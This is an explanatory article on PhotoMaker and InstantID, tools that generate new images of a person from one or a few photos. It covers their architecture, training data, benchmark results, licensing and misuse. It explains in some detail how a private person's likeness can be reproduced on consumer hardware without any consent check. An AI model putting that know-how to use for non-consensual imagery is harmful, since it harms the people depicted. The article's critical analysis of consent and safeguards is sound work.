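# InstantID and PhotoMaker: generating a person's likeness without training on that person, and its misuse

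## How image generators reproduce a particular face

PhotoMaker and InstantID are add-ons for open image generators. Each takes one or a few photos of a person and produces new pictures of that person within seconds, in whatever scene the user describes. Researchers at Tencent's ARC Lab and Nankai University built PhotoMaker and released its code in January 2024. The InstantX team and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu published InstantID the same month. Unlike the methods in common use until then, neither tool needs training on the person.

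Both teams ran their published experiments on SDXL (Stable Diffusion XL), an image generator from Stability AI. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) released the code and the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without its maker's oversight and attach other components to it.

### From noise to a picture

SDXL is a diffusion model: it starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. Training runs in the opposite direction. Engineers take a captioned picture, mix in a known amount of random noise, and adjust a neural network until it predicts that noise well. The quantity they minimise is the average of

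‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where ε is the noise that went in, z_t is the noisy picture at step t, c stands for the caption, and ε_θ is the network's prediction. To make a new picture, the finished network begins with pure noise, predicts the noise in it, subtracts a portion, and repeats. Fifty rounds is a common setting.

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, made denoising require much less computation by moving it into a compressed space. An encoder shrinks the picture to a small grid of numbers, the model denoises the grid, and a decoder turns the clean grid back into pixels in a single pass. Stable Diffusion and its successor SDXL both work this way.

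The prompt has to reach the grid somehow. A text encoder first splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, a picture or a face inside a model. In Stable Diffusion the text encoder comes from CLIP, a model that gives pictures and texts comparable embeddings. The embeddings then enter the network through cross-attention, the operation by which each part of the emerging picture draws on the prompt:

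softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Q holds the "queries", one row of numbers for each location on the grid. K and V hold the "keys" and "values", one row each for every token. Learned weight matrices produce the queries from the half-finished picture and the keys and values from the prompt. The product QKᵀ scores every location against every token, and dividing by √d, where d is the length of a row, keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax then turns the scores at each location into positive shares that add up to one, which *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes as a distribution over the tokens for each image patch. Each location receives a blend of the value rows in those proportions. With the prompt "a woman on a beach", a spot near the centre might draw mostly on "woman" and a spot at the lower edge mostly on "beach". The network repeats this in many layers and at every denoising step.

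In this formula, K and V don't have to come from words. Rombach and colleagues intended cross-attention to accept many kinds of input, and they also used it with layouts made of bounding boxes. It can accept a face too, provided something converts the face into suitable embeddings.

### Why a name works only for the famous

Stable Diffusion produces a recognisable likeness of a film star when prompted with the star's name, because its training data paired that name with the star's face many times. The data rarely or never paired a neighbour's name with the neighbour's face, so prompting with that name produces a stranger.

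Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many captioned photos of a person a model must be trained on before it can reproduce their likeness. They counted photos of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians in the two public datasets used to train three versions of Stable Diffusion. The smaller dataset has 2.3 billion captioned images. They then generated a thousand pictures of each person from short prompts containing the name, and scored their resemblance to real photos. For people with few photos in the datasets, the score was close to zero. It jumped at around 364 photos for celebrities and 234 for politicians in versions 1.1 and 1.5, and at around 527 and 369 in version 2.1. Fifteen human raters, shown pictures of 40 celebrities, agreed with the celebrity threshold 82.5% of the time.

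These are estimates from comparing different people within one trained model. A more direct test would train a new model for each photo count, but that would be too expensive. Verma and colleagues also did not test SDXL, so the exact numbers may not apply to it. The exceptions they found are more informative than the thresholds. The actress Thandiwe Newton had only 172 photos under that spelling, but the model reproduced her face fairly well because another 12,177 used the older spelling "Thandie". The model reproduced Cacee Cobb's face poorly, although she had 706 photos. She appears alone in only six of them, and Verma and colleagues suspect that the model could not learn which face belonged to her name. If they are right, having many photos online does not enable a generator to reproduce someone's face unless the captions link those photos to a name, and most people's captions do not.

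Even a detailed text description is not enough to reproduce a particular face. For *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022), Gal, Alaluf and colleagues paid crowd workers to describe particular objects well enough for an artist to recreate them, then gave the descriptions to an image generator. The generated images missed finer features, such as the colour pattern on a teapot. Faces differ less from one another than teapots do, so descriptions should work even less well for faces.

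### Training on one person's photos

Until 2024, people usually got an image generator to reproduce a particular face by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on new examples, in this case photos of one person. Fine-tuning methods differ mainly in how much of the model they change.

Gal and colleagues proposed Textual Inversion, in which the user supplies three to five images and a made-up word. Training leaves the generator frozen and adjusts only the word's embedding, a single list of numbers, until prompts like "a photo of" followed by the word reproduce the images. It minimises the same squared error as before, and the user needs to save only the embedding. Training took about two hours on two V100 data-centre graphics processors. The method captured the gist of a subject better than its exact shape, and in their remarks on social impact the team judged that it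 did not preserve identity well enough for convincing fakes of private individuals to be a concern.

In August 2022, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, let training alter every layer of the model. They captioned each photo with a rare token plus an ordinary noun, as in "a [V] dog", so that the model could reuse what it had learned about dogs in general while the token brought no old meaning with it. Training every layer on a handful of pictures makes all the dogs the model generates start to look like that one dog. To counter this, they had the original model generate about a thousand pictures of ordinary dogs and added a second error term that penalises the new model for drifting away from them. In a user study, 68% of answers favoured DreamBooth for resemblance to the subject and 22% favoured Textual Inversion. All 30 subjects in the test set were objects or pets, but other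 people applied the method to human faces. *Customizing Realistic Human Photos via Stacked ID Embedding*, the PhotoMaker paper (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2023), describes DreamBooth and its relatives as the most widely used option in both commercial and hobbyist applications.

Reports differ on how many photos and how much time the method needs. Ruiz and colleagues needed three to five photos and five minutes on an A100, a faster data-centre processor. Li and colleagues, writing about people and about larger models, cite dozens of photos and 10 to 30 minutes for each person. DreamBooth also requires storage because it produces a complete separate model for each subject. For example, *Text-image guided Diffusion Model for generating Deepfake celebrity interactions* (2023), which applied the method to celebrities, lists a checkpoint file along with the text encoder, the denoising network and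 the other parts.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, removed most of that burden. It freezes the original weights and adds a correction to selected weight matrices, with each correction stored as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, a correction of rank 8 needs 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Only the corrections go into the saved file, and anyone with the same base model can load it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports, based on model descriptions and online tutorials, that training can take as few as 20 images, 24 GB of video memory and about 15 minutes. The paper calls this consumer-grade, though it requires an expensive gaming machine. The time and memory figures come from a tutorial video, so they are probably better than average.

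### The photo as an input

Gal and colleagues had already suggested avoiding this wait by training an encoder to compute the embedding directly from the images, instead of searching for it separately for each subject. Tuning-free methods use this idea. Developers train the encoder once, on pictures of a large number of people. Users can then supply a new person's photo as an input, along with the prompt, without training anything.

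An early example is FastComposer, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It takes CLIP's embedding of the photo, merges it with the embedding of a word such as "woman" in the prompt, and passes the result to cross-attention in that word's place. Xiao, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *FastComposer*, compared it with the fine-tuning methods on 15 celebrities and 30 prompts each:

| Method | Photos per person | What training changes for each person | Total time | Peak memory |
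|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 5 | one word's embedding | 2,500 s | 17 GB |
| DreamBooth | 5 | the whole model | 1,084 s | 40 GB |
| FastComposer | 1 | nothing | 2 s | 6 GB |

Plain Stable Diffusion needed two seconds and 6 GB in the same test, so personalisation added almost no time or memory. FastComposer also scored highest on identity fidelity, which is how closely the generated face resembles the person in the input photo, with 51% against 27% for DreamBooth. This score is less trustworthy than the timings, since it comes from FaceNet, a face-recognition model that Verma and colleagues tried and dropped because it had trouble telling apart individuals from some demographic groups.

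FastComposer was limited by a small training set consisting mainly of headshots. The photo also tended to overpower the prompt, so Xiao and colleagues had to run the first 20 to 40% of the denoising steps on text alone, to set the layout before introducing the face. Li and colleagues attribute this sort of problem in earlier encoders to training that used the same image as both input and target, which taught the network to copy the expression and camera angle along with the identity. They add that a single photo gives the model too little information to work out which features belong to the person. FastComposer's training also altered the generator itself. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *InstantID*, object to methods of this type because they lose compatibility with the many customised models that hobbyists share.

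IP-Adapter, from Tencent AI Lab, avoided that last problem. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*, left the generator frozen and gave the reference picture its own cross-attention layers alongside the ones for text. They trained the 22 million added parameters once, on about 10 million captioned images, and the same adapter then worked with other models derived from the same base. But it was built for pictures of any kind, and it fell short on faces. The team reports that its images resemble the reference in content and style but, unlike those from Textual Inversion and DreamBooth, cannot stay highly consistent with a particular subject.

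Poor likeness probably comes from the use of CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions. A caption seldom describes a face in enough detail to identify the person, so Wang and colleagues argue that CLIP's embeddings capture mostly composition, style and colour. They have an interest in saying so, since their InstantID replaces CLIP, but Verma and colleagues, who had no competing product, also concluded that CLIP-type embeddings cannot reliably measure how similar two people's faces are. The alternative is an embedding from a face-recognition model, which is trained to tell people apart and so gives similar numbers to different photos of one person. IP-Adapter's makers switched to this kind of embedding in a later version for faces, according to a short history of the field in *FPGA* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024). InstantID also uses one, while PhotoMaker kept CLIP but retrained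 part of it and used several photos per person.

All this is history in one respect, since general image editors now accept a reference photo as a matter of course.

### A file for each person, or none

Fine-tuning a model on a real person produces a file, such as a LoRA, that can be shared. On Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, Hawkins and colleagues found that uploaders usually put the person's name in the title and added searchable tags to help others find the file. The site shows download figures and accepts requests from people who want their likeness removed, but removal does not reach copies that users have already downloaded. Still, the people depicted can search for these files and complain to the site, and researchers can count the files, which is how the Oxford team arrived at its total of tens of thousands.

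A tuning-free tool produces no separate file for each person it depicts. Xiao and colleagues list "zero extra storage for new subjects" among FastComposer's advantages, and it is one for anyone running a portrait service. For the person in the photo, it means there is no model page with their name, an upload date or a download count. The pictures may surface if the user posts them, but the tool cannot be linked to a particular victim beforehand. The only file in circulation is the adapter, which is identical for every user and every face, so a hosting site could not delete it to protect one person without withdrawing it from everybody.

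## PhotoMaker: putting photos of a person into the text prompt

PhotoMaker converts each photo of a person into an embedding of the same length as a word's and inserts it into the prompt. SDXL's existing cross-attention layers then use these embeddings to put the person's face in the picture. Li and colleagues wanted to combine the speed of encoders like FastComposer with DreamBooth's ability to learn from several photos of a person.

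### From photos to prompt

Suppose a user supplies four photos of a man and the prompt "a man wearing a spacesuit". The method in the paper has five steps:

1. Fill everything in each photo except the person's body with random noise, so that the background and any bystanders don't affect the result.
2. Pass each photo through CLIP's image encoder. CLIP learned from ordinary pictures, not from people cut out against noise, so the team retrained some of its layers. An added layer then brings the output to the length of a word embedding.
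3. Take the embedding of the class word, which is the ordinary noun for the person (here "man"), and fuse it with each photo's embedding in a small neural network. This gives four embeddings, each carrying both a face and the idea of a man.
4. Stack the four embeddings as the rows of one matrix, which the paper calls the stacked ID embedding.
5. Delete the row for "man" from the prompt and put the stack in its place.

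PhotoMaker replaces one row of the prompt with N rows, one for each photo, so a prompt of L rows becomes L+N−1 rows long. CLIP's text encoder pads every prompt to 77 rows, so with four photos the length would be 77 + 4 − 1 = 80. The released software keeps the total at 77 because it repeats the class word once per photo before padding the prompt, so the extra rows take the place of padding. *BeyondFacial* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also reports a length of 77.

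Cross-attention computes its keys and values from the altered prompt in the usual way. Each part of the face being generated can draw on all four photos at once, weighted by the attention scores. Li and colleagues added no new layers to the generator, but they trained LoRA corrections for its attention layers and used the same corrections for every person. They also ran the first denoising steps on text alone, a technique from FastComposer.

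### Changing the class word, and mixing people

Each row in the stack combines the class word with a face, so a user can change the person's apparent age or sex by editing one word. Replacing "woman" with "girl" makes the fusing network combine the same photos with a different noun, which shifts every row towards a child. The control is coarse, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that some older face-editing methods change age more precisely. They also found that the original sex becomes harder to override with more photos, using Dwayne Johnson as an example.

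Photos of two people produce a blended face for a related reason. During training, every stack held photos of one person, so the model learned to draw a single face that fits all the rows. If half the rows come from photos of Barack Obama and half from photos of Joe Biden, it still draws one face, with features of both. Users can shift the balance by changing how many of the photos show each man, or by multiplying one man's embeddings by a larger number. The same design prevents PhotoMaker from placing two chosen people side by side in one picture, which the paper lists as a limitation.

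### Training on celebrities' photos

Training PhotoMaker required several varied photos of each of many people. Existing collections either didn't record who was in each picture or showed little beyond the face, so Li, Cao and colleagues built their own. They took celebrities' names from two research datasets, VoxCeleb1 (voice recordings) and VGGFace2 (face photos), and downloaded about 100 images per name from a search engine. *PhotoMaker*, in the version accepted by the CVPR computer vision conference, mentions only VGGFace2 as the source of names.

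Software then discarded small images and small faces. To identify the named person in a group photo, the team computed face-recognition embeddings and kept the face most similar to those in the other images for that name. They dropped images whose faces differed strongly from the rest, cropped the others so that the face filled more than 10% of the frame, and had a model caption each one, retrying until the caption contained a class word. About 112,000 images of 13,000 people remained, or roughly nine per person. If the search returned 100 images for each of those names, the filters removed more than 90% of them.

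Li and colleagues say nothing in the paper or its supplement about whether these people consented, and their closing discussion of ethics covers only what users might do. Training on the collection took two weeks on eight A100 processors, or about 2,700 processor-hours.

### Speed, likeness and fit to the prompt

The main test used 25 people, 40 prompts and four images per prompt, so each method produced 4,000 pictures. The people ranged from Alan Turing to Taylor Swift, and none of them were in PhotoMaker's training set. Li and colleagues measured prompt match with CLIP, face similarity with the face-recognition model FaceNet, and variety as the average visual difference between the generated faces:

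| Method | Prompt match (CLIP-T, %) | Face similarity (%) | Variety of faces (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | 29.8 | 49.8 | 49.1 | 1,284 |
| Textual Inversion | 24.0 | 54.3 | 59.3 | 2,400 |
| FastComposer | 28.7 | 61.0 | 45.4 | 8 |
| IP-Adapter | 25.1 | 67.1 | 52.4 | 12 |
| PhotoMaker | 26.1 | 61.8 | 57.7 | 10 |

PhotoMaker's clearest advantage over DreamBooth was speed, as it took ten seconds where DreamBooth took 21 minutes on the same V100 processor. Its face similarity, measured with FaceNet, was also 12 points higher than DreamBooth's, though 5 points lower than IP-Adapter's. *FaceSnap* (2026) independently found a similar gap between PhotoMaker and IP-Adapter, with FaceNet scores of 61.7 and 67.6.

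The PhotoMaker paper says its method had the highest CLIP-T score, which measures how well images match their prompts, but in the paper's own table the method came third of five, behind DreamBooth and FastComposer. The accepted version still contains the error.

PhotoMaker did better with human judges than on the automatic scores. Forty participants each compared 20 sets of pictures from four unnamed methods and picked the best on four questions, giving 3,200 votes. In the conference supplement, Li and colleagues report that PhotoMaker took 56.1% of the votes for matching the prompt, against 28.4% for DreamBooth. They suspect that CLIP-T measures only whether the requested object appears, while people also care whether it fits the scene. That may be right, but it doesn't support the claim about the table.

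The same vote casts doubt on the face-similarity ranking. Asked which pictures looked most like the person, participants chose PhotoMaker 38.0% of the time, FastComposer 24.9%, DreamBooth 23.0% and IP-Adapter, which had the highest FaceNet score, only 14.0%. The rankings may differ because the team scored each generated face against the same photos they had supplied as inputs. A method that copies the pose and expression of its input may therefore score higher than a human viewer would rate it. Differences of a few points in this score are weak evidence, whichever method they favour.

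### What several photos add

To find out which parts of the design mattered, the team ran ablations, changing one part at a time and retraining the model for an eighth of the usual number of steps. The first compared ways of combining the photos. Stacking the embeddings gave a face similarity of 53.6, against 48.8 for averaging them into one. Stacking keeps both a profile and a frontal view available to cross-attention instead of blurring them together. It scored slightly lower on prompt match (28.0 against 28.7) and variety (55.0 against 56.3).

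In the second ablation, the team trained the model on altered copies of the picture it had to reproduce, imitating how most earlier encoders were trained. Face similarity rose from 53.6 to 60.4, but variety fell from 55.0 to 51.7. Like those encoders, a model trained this way copies too much of its input, so its faces score well for resemblance but vary little between pictures. Li and colleagues accepted a lower similarity score to avoid this.

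The accepted version dropped that comparison for another, which is less flattering to the idea of stacking. With the same training data, Li and colleagues found a similarity of 63.5 for a model trained on single photos and 63.9 for one trained on stacks. Variety rose from 49.8 to 55.6 and prompt match from 27.0 to 28.6. So the main benefit of stacking was that the person could look different from picture to picture and follow the prompt better, with hardly any gain in resemblance. (What appears to be the same stacked model scores 53.6 in one table of this version and 63.9 in the next, without explanation, so only comparisons within a table are safe.)

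Using ten photos instead of one raises face similarity by only about three points in the supplement's chart, and the second photo adds the most. Prompt match falls steadily as photos are added, by about half a point in total. TencentARC tells users of its public demo, *PhotoMaker V2*, that one image is enough but more are better, and that the face should fill most of the frame.

### People the base model doesn't know

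SDXL's training data probably included many images of celebrities, so tests on celebrities don't show whether a likeness comes from PhotoMaker or from SDXL itself. In a small test in the conference supplement, Li et al. ran ten prompts on each of 12 sets of one to three images, some showing their colleagues and others showing faces invented by image generators. SDXL cannot have learned the invented faces under anyone's name.

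PhotoMaker scored 66.7 for face similarity, against 69.2 for FastComposer, 61.4 for IP-Adapter and 37.7 for DreamBooth. Its faces were also the most varied, scoring 52.5 against 39.1 for FastComposer. Nothing in these results suggests that PhotoMaker depends on the person being famous. Its similarity score was 61.8 in the main test, but the rise doesn't mean that unknown faces are easier, because the prompts and the number of photos differ. Twelve sets is a small sample, and the supplement doesn't give separate results for the real colleagues.

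The paper also tests two people who were prominent in AI but whom SDXL could not draw, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. The team tried their names and then their job titles, and SDXL drew strangers each time. Given photos of them, PhotoMaker produced recognisable pictures. These examples are hand-picked and unscored, but they show well that PhotoMaker needs neither a name nor the hundreds of captioned training photos that, by Verma and colleagues' estimate, make a name work. PhotoMaker adds convenience and control for film stars, whom SDXL can already draw by name, but it provides the whole likeness for nearly everyone else.

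### Release and safeguards

Tencent's ARC Lab released PhotoMaker on 15 January 2024, according to the project's instructions, TencentARC's *PhotoMaker* (2024). It had put a licence file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by 13 January, according to TencentARC's *Commit History* (2024). The licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, modify and sell the software. According to TencentARC's *PhotoMaker Model Card*, the adapter works with any model based on SDXL, and so with the many variants that hobbyists have made.

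SourcePulse, a site that tracks open-source projects, lists PhotoMaker's minimum graphics memory as 11 GB, which is within the range of gaming cards, so it doesn't need a data centre. In the *FaceSnap* test, PhotoMaker used 15.1 GB and took 4.6 seconds per picture.

In their statement on broader impact, Li and colleagues warn of "inappropriate use of generated portraits", malicious tampering with images and the spread of false information. They call for ethical guidelines and responsible use but propose no specific measures. The statement describes people making portraits of themselves, but on the project page Li and colleagues offer pictures "for anyone in any style within seconds". In a disclaimer in the instructions, the developers ask users to obey local laws and behave responsibly, and accept no responsibility for misuse. Neither the instructions nor the demo's list of steps includes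 a check that the person in the photo has agreed.

### Version 2

Version 2 was uploaded on 22 July 2024, according to Wauplin's *Upload photomaker.bin with huggingface_hub*. It combines CLIP's output with a face-recognition embedding and gives each photo two rows in the prompt instead of one. The developers advertise better identity fidelity and control than in version 1, but TencentARC's *PhotoMaker V2 Model Card* offers no measurements to support this. The card also repeats the limits stated for version 1: results are worse for Asian men's faces, and hands often come out wrong. For version 1, the developers had suggested typing "asian" before the class word when the photos show an Asian face.

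Full-length pictures are another weakness, as noted in the original paper. Zhang and colleagues showed that, from the same starting noise, inserting the photo can turn a full-body scene into a close-up of the face. They attribute this to the face embedding disrupting the rest of the prompt. The training crops, in which a face always filled more than a tenth of the frame, probably contribute too. In their test of PhotoMaker version 2, with 12 people and 20 prompts describing whole-body actions, face similarity was only 52.0. They chose prompts that suit the fix they were promoting, but *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) reports that newer general-purpose image models also lose much of a person's likeness as the face takes up less of the picture.

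### How much people use it

By June 2026, TencentARC's *photomaker* page on Replicate, a company that runs models on its own servers for paying customers, showed 8.7 million runs. That is good evidence of heavy and lasting use. The count does not measure users or pictures, since a single portrait app could account for a large share of the runs, and one run can return several pictures or fail. It also does not show who was in the photos, whether they had agreed, or what the prompts requested.

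Replicate's total leaves out everyone who runs PhotoMaker elsewhere. ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models on one's own computer, has a built-in PhotoMaker component, documented on its *PhotoMakerEncode* page. When people make pictures this way, no company sees their photos or prompts.

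## InstantID: steering the picture with face recognition

InstantID works from a single photo and leaves the words of the prompt unchanged. It feeds an embedding from a face-recognition model into SDXL through extra cross-attention layers and through a second network, IdentityNet, that runs beside the generator. Wang and colleagues chose a face-recognition model because they thought CLIP, which PhotoMaker kept, captured identity too vaguely.

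InstantID instead uses antelopev2, a set of face models from the InsightFace project. These models find the face in the photo and turn it into an embedding, which a small trained layer converts into the format of the text embeddings. If a user supplies several photos, InstantID averages their embeddings, whereas PhotoMaker stacks them.

A face-recognition embedding also encodes traits such as age and sex. When Wang and colleagues left the prompt empty, InstantID still reproduced the person's age and expression, though it sometimes got the sex wrong. They list as a limitation that the embedding ties these traits together, which makes it hard to edit one without changing the others.

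### The image adapter

The first route is an image adapter that works like IP-Adapter but uses the face embedding instead of CLIP's:

Attention(Q, K_text, V_text) + λ · Attention(Q, K_face, V_face)

The first term is SDXL's ordinary cross-attention to the prompt. The second term uses newly trained matrices to compute keys and values from the face embedding, and λ sets how much this term contributes.

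At λ = 0 the second term vanishes, and the face can influence the picture only through IdentityNet. As λ rises towards 1, the face's term grows at each location while the prompt's term stays the same. The prompt therefore makes up less of the total, so likeness improves but control through words weakens. The developers recommend lowering λ if the picture doesn't follow the prompt or its colours look oversaturated.

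InstantID computes attention to the face separately from attention to the words, and each set of attention weights must add up to one. *DynamicID* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that every location in the picture therefore takes in a fixed amount of face information, even where it is irrelevant, and that this can disturb what the original model would have drawn. In PhotoMaker, the face and the words share one set of weights, so a patch of sky can draw on the word "sky" and take almost nothing from the face.

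### IdentityNet

Wang and colleagues argue that an adapter alone forces a bad trade, since turning up the face turns down the prompt. Their second route, IdentityNet, is a modified ControlNet. ControlNet is an earlier method for steering a diffusion model with a sketch, a depth map or a body pose. It makes a trainable copy of the generator's encoder, the half of the network that takes in the noisy picture, and adds the copy's output to that of the frozen original. In simplified form:

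y = F(x) + Z₂(F′(x + Z₁(p)))

F is a block of the original network, F′ is its copy, x is the block's input and p is the steering picture. Z₁ and Z₂ are layers whose weights start at zero, so the copy begins to affect the output only as training proceeds.

IdentityNet differs from a standard ControlNet in two ways. Its steering picture shows only five facial points: the eyes, the nose and two points on the mouth. Its cross-attention layers receive the face embedding instead of the text prompt, so that the person's identity guides the network without interference from general descriptions of faces and backgrounds.

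A detailed map of the face would have been hard to obtain because the training photos show whole scenes in which the face is often small. It would also have locked in features a user may want to change, such as the face's shape or whether the mouth is open. Wang and colleagues found that with no points at all, the face was too loosely constrained and the pictures were often unsatisfactory.

Other researchers disagree about whether five points are too many or too few. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *ConsistentID*, blame the points for rigid faces, while *FaceSnap* describes them as too loose to preserve a likeness and uses 72 instead. In its tests, removing the 72 points lowered face similarity from 70.6 to 61.3. That result is for a different network, but it suggests that a detailed map improves likeness, with the drawback Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

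### One photo and one prompt

The sample code that Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) published with the tool starts from a photo of the AI researcher Yann LeCun and a prompt for a film-noir ink sketch of a man. It runs as follows:

1. Antelopev2 detects the faces in the photo and the code keeps the largest. This gives one embedding and the positions of the five points.
2. The code draws the points as a simple picture.
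3. SDXL's text encoders turn the prompt into embeddings, and the trained layer converts the face embedding to match.
4. The generator starts from random noise. At every denoising step, IdentityNet takes in the noisy picture, the points and the face embedding, and the code adds its output to the generator's at a strength of 0.8.
5. In the same step, the generator's cross-attention layers draw on the prompt and, with λ also set to 0.8, on the face.
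6. After the last step, the decoder turns the result into pixels.

The prompt controls the style, clothes and setting, while the model receives the face through two routes. The facial keypoints also carry over the position and direction of LeCun's head in the photo. A user who wants another pose can take the keypoints from a different picture, even one of somebody else.

The sample code runs on YamerMIX, an SDXL variant that a hobbyist shared on Civitai. It can use a variant because InstantID doesn't change the base model's weights. But InstantID can't work unless antelopev2 finds a face. *One Diffusion to Generate Them All* (2024) reports that InstantID failed on non-human characters for this reason.

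### Sixty million training images

Wang and colleagues trained the adapter and IdentityNet on 48 H800 data-centre processors and kept SDXL frozen. They used LAION-Face, a public collection of 50 million captioned images, and another 10 million pictures of people gathered from the internet and captioned with software. Together, the two sets contain more than 500 times as many images as PhotoMaker's training set. Unlike PhotoMaker, InstantID could be trained on pictures not sorted by person, because antelopev2 could already tell people apart.

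This convenience probably has a drawback. Wang and colleagues describe no step that pairs two photos of the same person, so InstantID apparently learned by reproducing the same picture that supplied its embedding and points. Li and colleagues had avoided training PhotoMaker this way because it encourages the model to copy the input picture.

Wang and colleagues don't discuss whether the people in these images agreed to this use. Their brief remarks on ethics concern offensive or culturally inappropriate pictures that the tool might produce. It is also unclear whether people agreed to the use of their photos to train antelopev2. A face-recognition model learns from large numbers of photos labelled by person, and Wang and colleagues don't identify those photos or explain how InsightFace obtained them. InsightFace restricts its training data to non-commercial research, but that restriction applies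 to later users and doesn't show that the people depicted consented.

### Pictures without scores

In the InstantID paper, Wang and colleagues support their claims with sample pictures and give no table of scores. They set the pictures beside the output of a face-swapping program from InsightFace, three versions of IP-Adapter, and LoRAs downloaded from Civitai, including ones of Jackie Chan and Emma Watson.

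The InstantID paper concludes from its LoRA comparison that the method gives competitive results from one photo and no training, and its introduction says the method can surpass LoRAs. A few selected pictures of film stars cannot support the stronger claim. But the weaker claim matters more for the people depicted because, if true, it would make a LoRA file with the star's name on it unnecessary.

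The paper includes no PhotoMaker pictures either. Only later papers compare the two methods, and the researchers who wrote them were promoting methods of their own. They had a motive to make both tools look weak, but little reason to favour one over the other.

### InstantID and PhotoMaker side by side

Three teams scored both methods with FaceNet for face similarity and CLIP for prompt match. All figures are percentages, and only figures within a row are comparable, because the people and prompts differ:

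| Test | Face similarity, PhotoMaker | Face similarity, InstantID | Prompt match, PhotoMaker | Prompt match, InstantID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 69.3 | 76.5 | 30.7 | 30.3 |
| Hu and colleagues (PhotoMaker version 2) | 59.2 | 72.3 | 23.8 | 23.3 |
| *FaceSnap* | 61.7 | 71.1 | 30.5 | 32.8 |

InstantID leads on face similarity in every comparison, by 7 to 13 points. Similarity was measured with FaceNet, not antelopev2, so the lead isn't simply because InstantID was scored with the same model that supplied its input. There is no consistent winner on prompt match. In the *FaceSnap* test, InstantID needed 19.8 GB of graphics memory and 5.4 seconds per picture, nearly 5 GB and about a second more than PhotoMaker.

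*PuLID* (2024) reports a far larger gap in face similarity, 0.193 for PhotoMaker against 0.614 for InstantID on a set called Unsplash-50. This gap deserves less weight because the team ran PhotoMaker on standard SDXL instead of the fast variant, with which it worked poorly. *One Diffusion to Generate Them All* lists the same 0.193 for PhotoMaker, which looks copied rather than measured again.

Part of InstantID's lead comes from copying the photo. Hu and colleagues added a facial expression and a head direction to their prompts, then used software to check whether the pictures matched. The expression score is the probability a classifier assigns to the requested expression, and PhotoMaker's second version scored 24.3% against InstantID's 15.1%. For head direction, which had four possible categories, PhotoMaker scored 86.9% and InstantID 26.4%, which is about chance if the requests were spread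 evenly across the categories.

That result follows from the design. The user asks for a side view in the text prompt, but IdentityNet doesn't receive the prompt, and the five points normally come from the input photo. Someone who supplies points from a side view should do much better, so the score measures how well the prompt controls the picture, not the limits of the tool. Expression is harder to control this way because the five points contain little information about it.

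*AnyPhoto* (Yuan, 2026) measured copying more directly, though without PhotoMaker. The test compares each generated face with the reference photo and with a second real photo of the same person. Of 16 methods, InstantID scored highest on similarity to both the reference (0.734) and the second photo (0.464), but it also had the worst score for copying and the lowest prompt match. The two real photos had a similarity of only 0.521 to each other. InstantID's faces therefore resembled the reference photo more than another photo of the same person did, which means that they kept features of the photo as well as of the person.

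Neither method is good at showing a whole figure. Zhang and colleagues found that InstantID tends to produce a close-up of the head with the requested scene behind it. PhotoMaker makes the head smaller but often leaves the person at the edge of the frame, with part of the body missing.

### What has overtaken them

Later specialist methods improved likeness less than they improved other aspects of the picture. *PuLID* (April 2024) scored 0.659 for likeness on Unsplash-50, against InstantID's 0.614, and kept more of the base model's lighting, style and layout. *PSTF-AttControl* (2025) reports a lead of 0.033 over InstantID on the same SDXL base, measured with antelopev2, which should have favoured InstantID.

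In Yuan's test, a newer method called WithAnyone nearly matched InstantID on similarity to the second photo (0.460 against 0.464) with less than half the copying (0.144 against 0.337). WithAnyone can also place several chosen people in one picture. The InstantID paper shows pictures of several people, made by assigning each person to a region, but the released tool uses only the largest face it finds.

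General image editors were slower to catch up. In Yuan's test, FLUX.1 Kontext and Qwen-Image-Edit, both from 2025, scored only about 0.41 for similarity to the reference photo. But *Beyond Facial Consistency* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported a face similarity score of 0.852 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, against 0.752 for InfiniteYou, a specialist method from 2025. GPT-Image-2 also matched the prompts better. Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 0.593 for face similarity.

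That test did not include InstantID or PhotoMaker, so the comparison is indirect. GPT-Image-2 is probably now better than both at making a good portrait from one photo, though some other editors may still be worse than InstantID on likeness alone. Editors also lose the likeness over repeated edits. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, from a company that sells a remedy for this problem, reports that GPT-Image-2's similarity score fell from about 0.71 to 0.53 over four successive edits.

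GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2 run only on their makers' systems, but InstantID and PhotoMaker are still available to anyone who wants to generate a likeness on their own computer.

### Release and the licence dispute

InstantX describes itself as an independent research team that releases generative models "out of common interests". It published the InstantID report on 15 January 2024 and the code and weights on 22 January. A day later, InstantID became part of Diffusers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running diffusion models.

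InstantID's terms of use are inconsistent. One version of the instructions on GitHub puts the whole project under the Apache licence, the permissive licence that PhotoMaker also uses. In another, Wang and colleagues apply that licence to the code, warn that InsightFace allows its face models only for non-commercial research, and don't mention InstantID's own weights. A copy with news up to April 2024 adds that the weights are also for research only. But Wang and colleagues had labelled the weights Apache 2.0 on Hugging Face, and the label was still there about a year after the upload.

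A Hugging Face user called ostris objected to the Apache 2.0 label in *Unfortunately, this is non commercial usage only and cannot be Apache 2.0*. InsightFace restricts its training data, and the models trained with that data, to non-commercial use. Ostris argued that the restriction therefore also applies to any weights trained on InsightFace embeddings, including InstantID's. Otherwise, ostris said, anyone could avoid the licence by training a free clone of the face model on its outputs.

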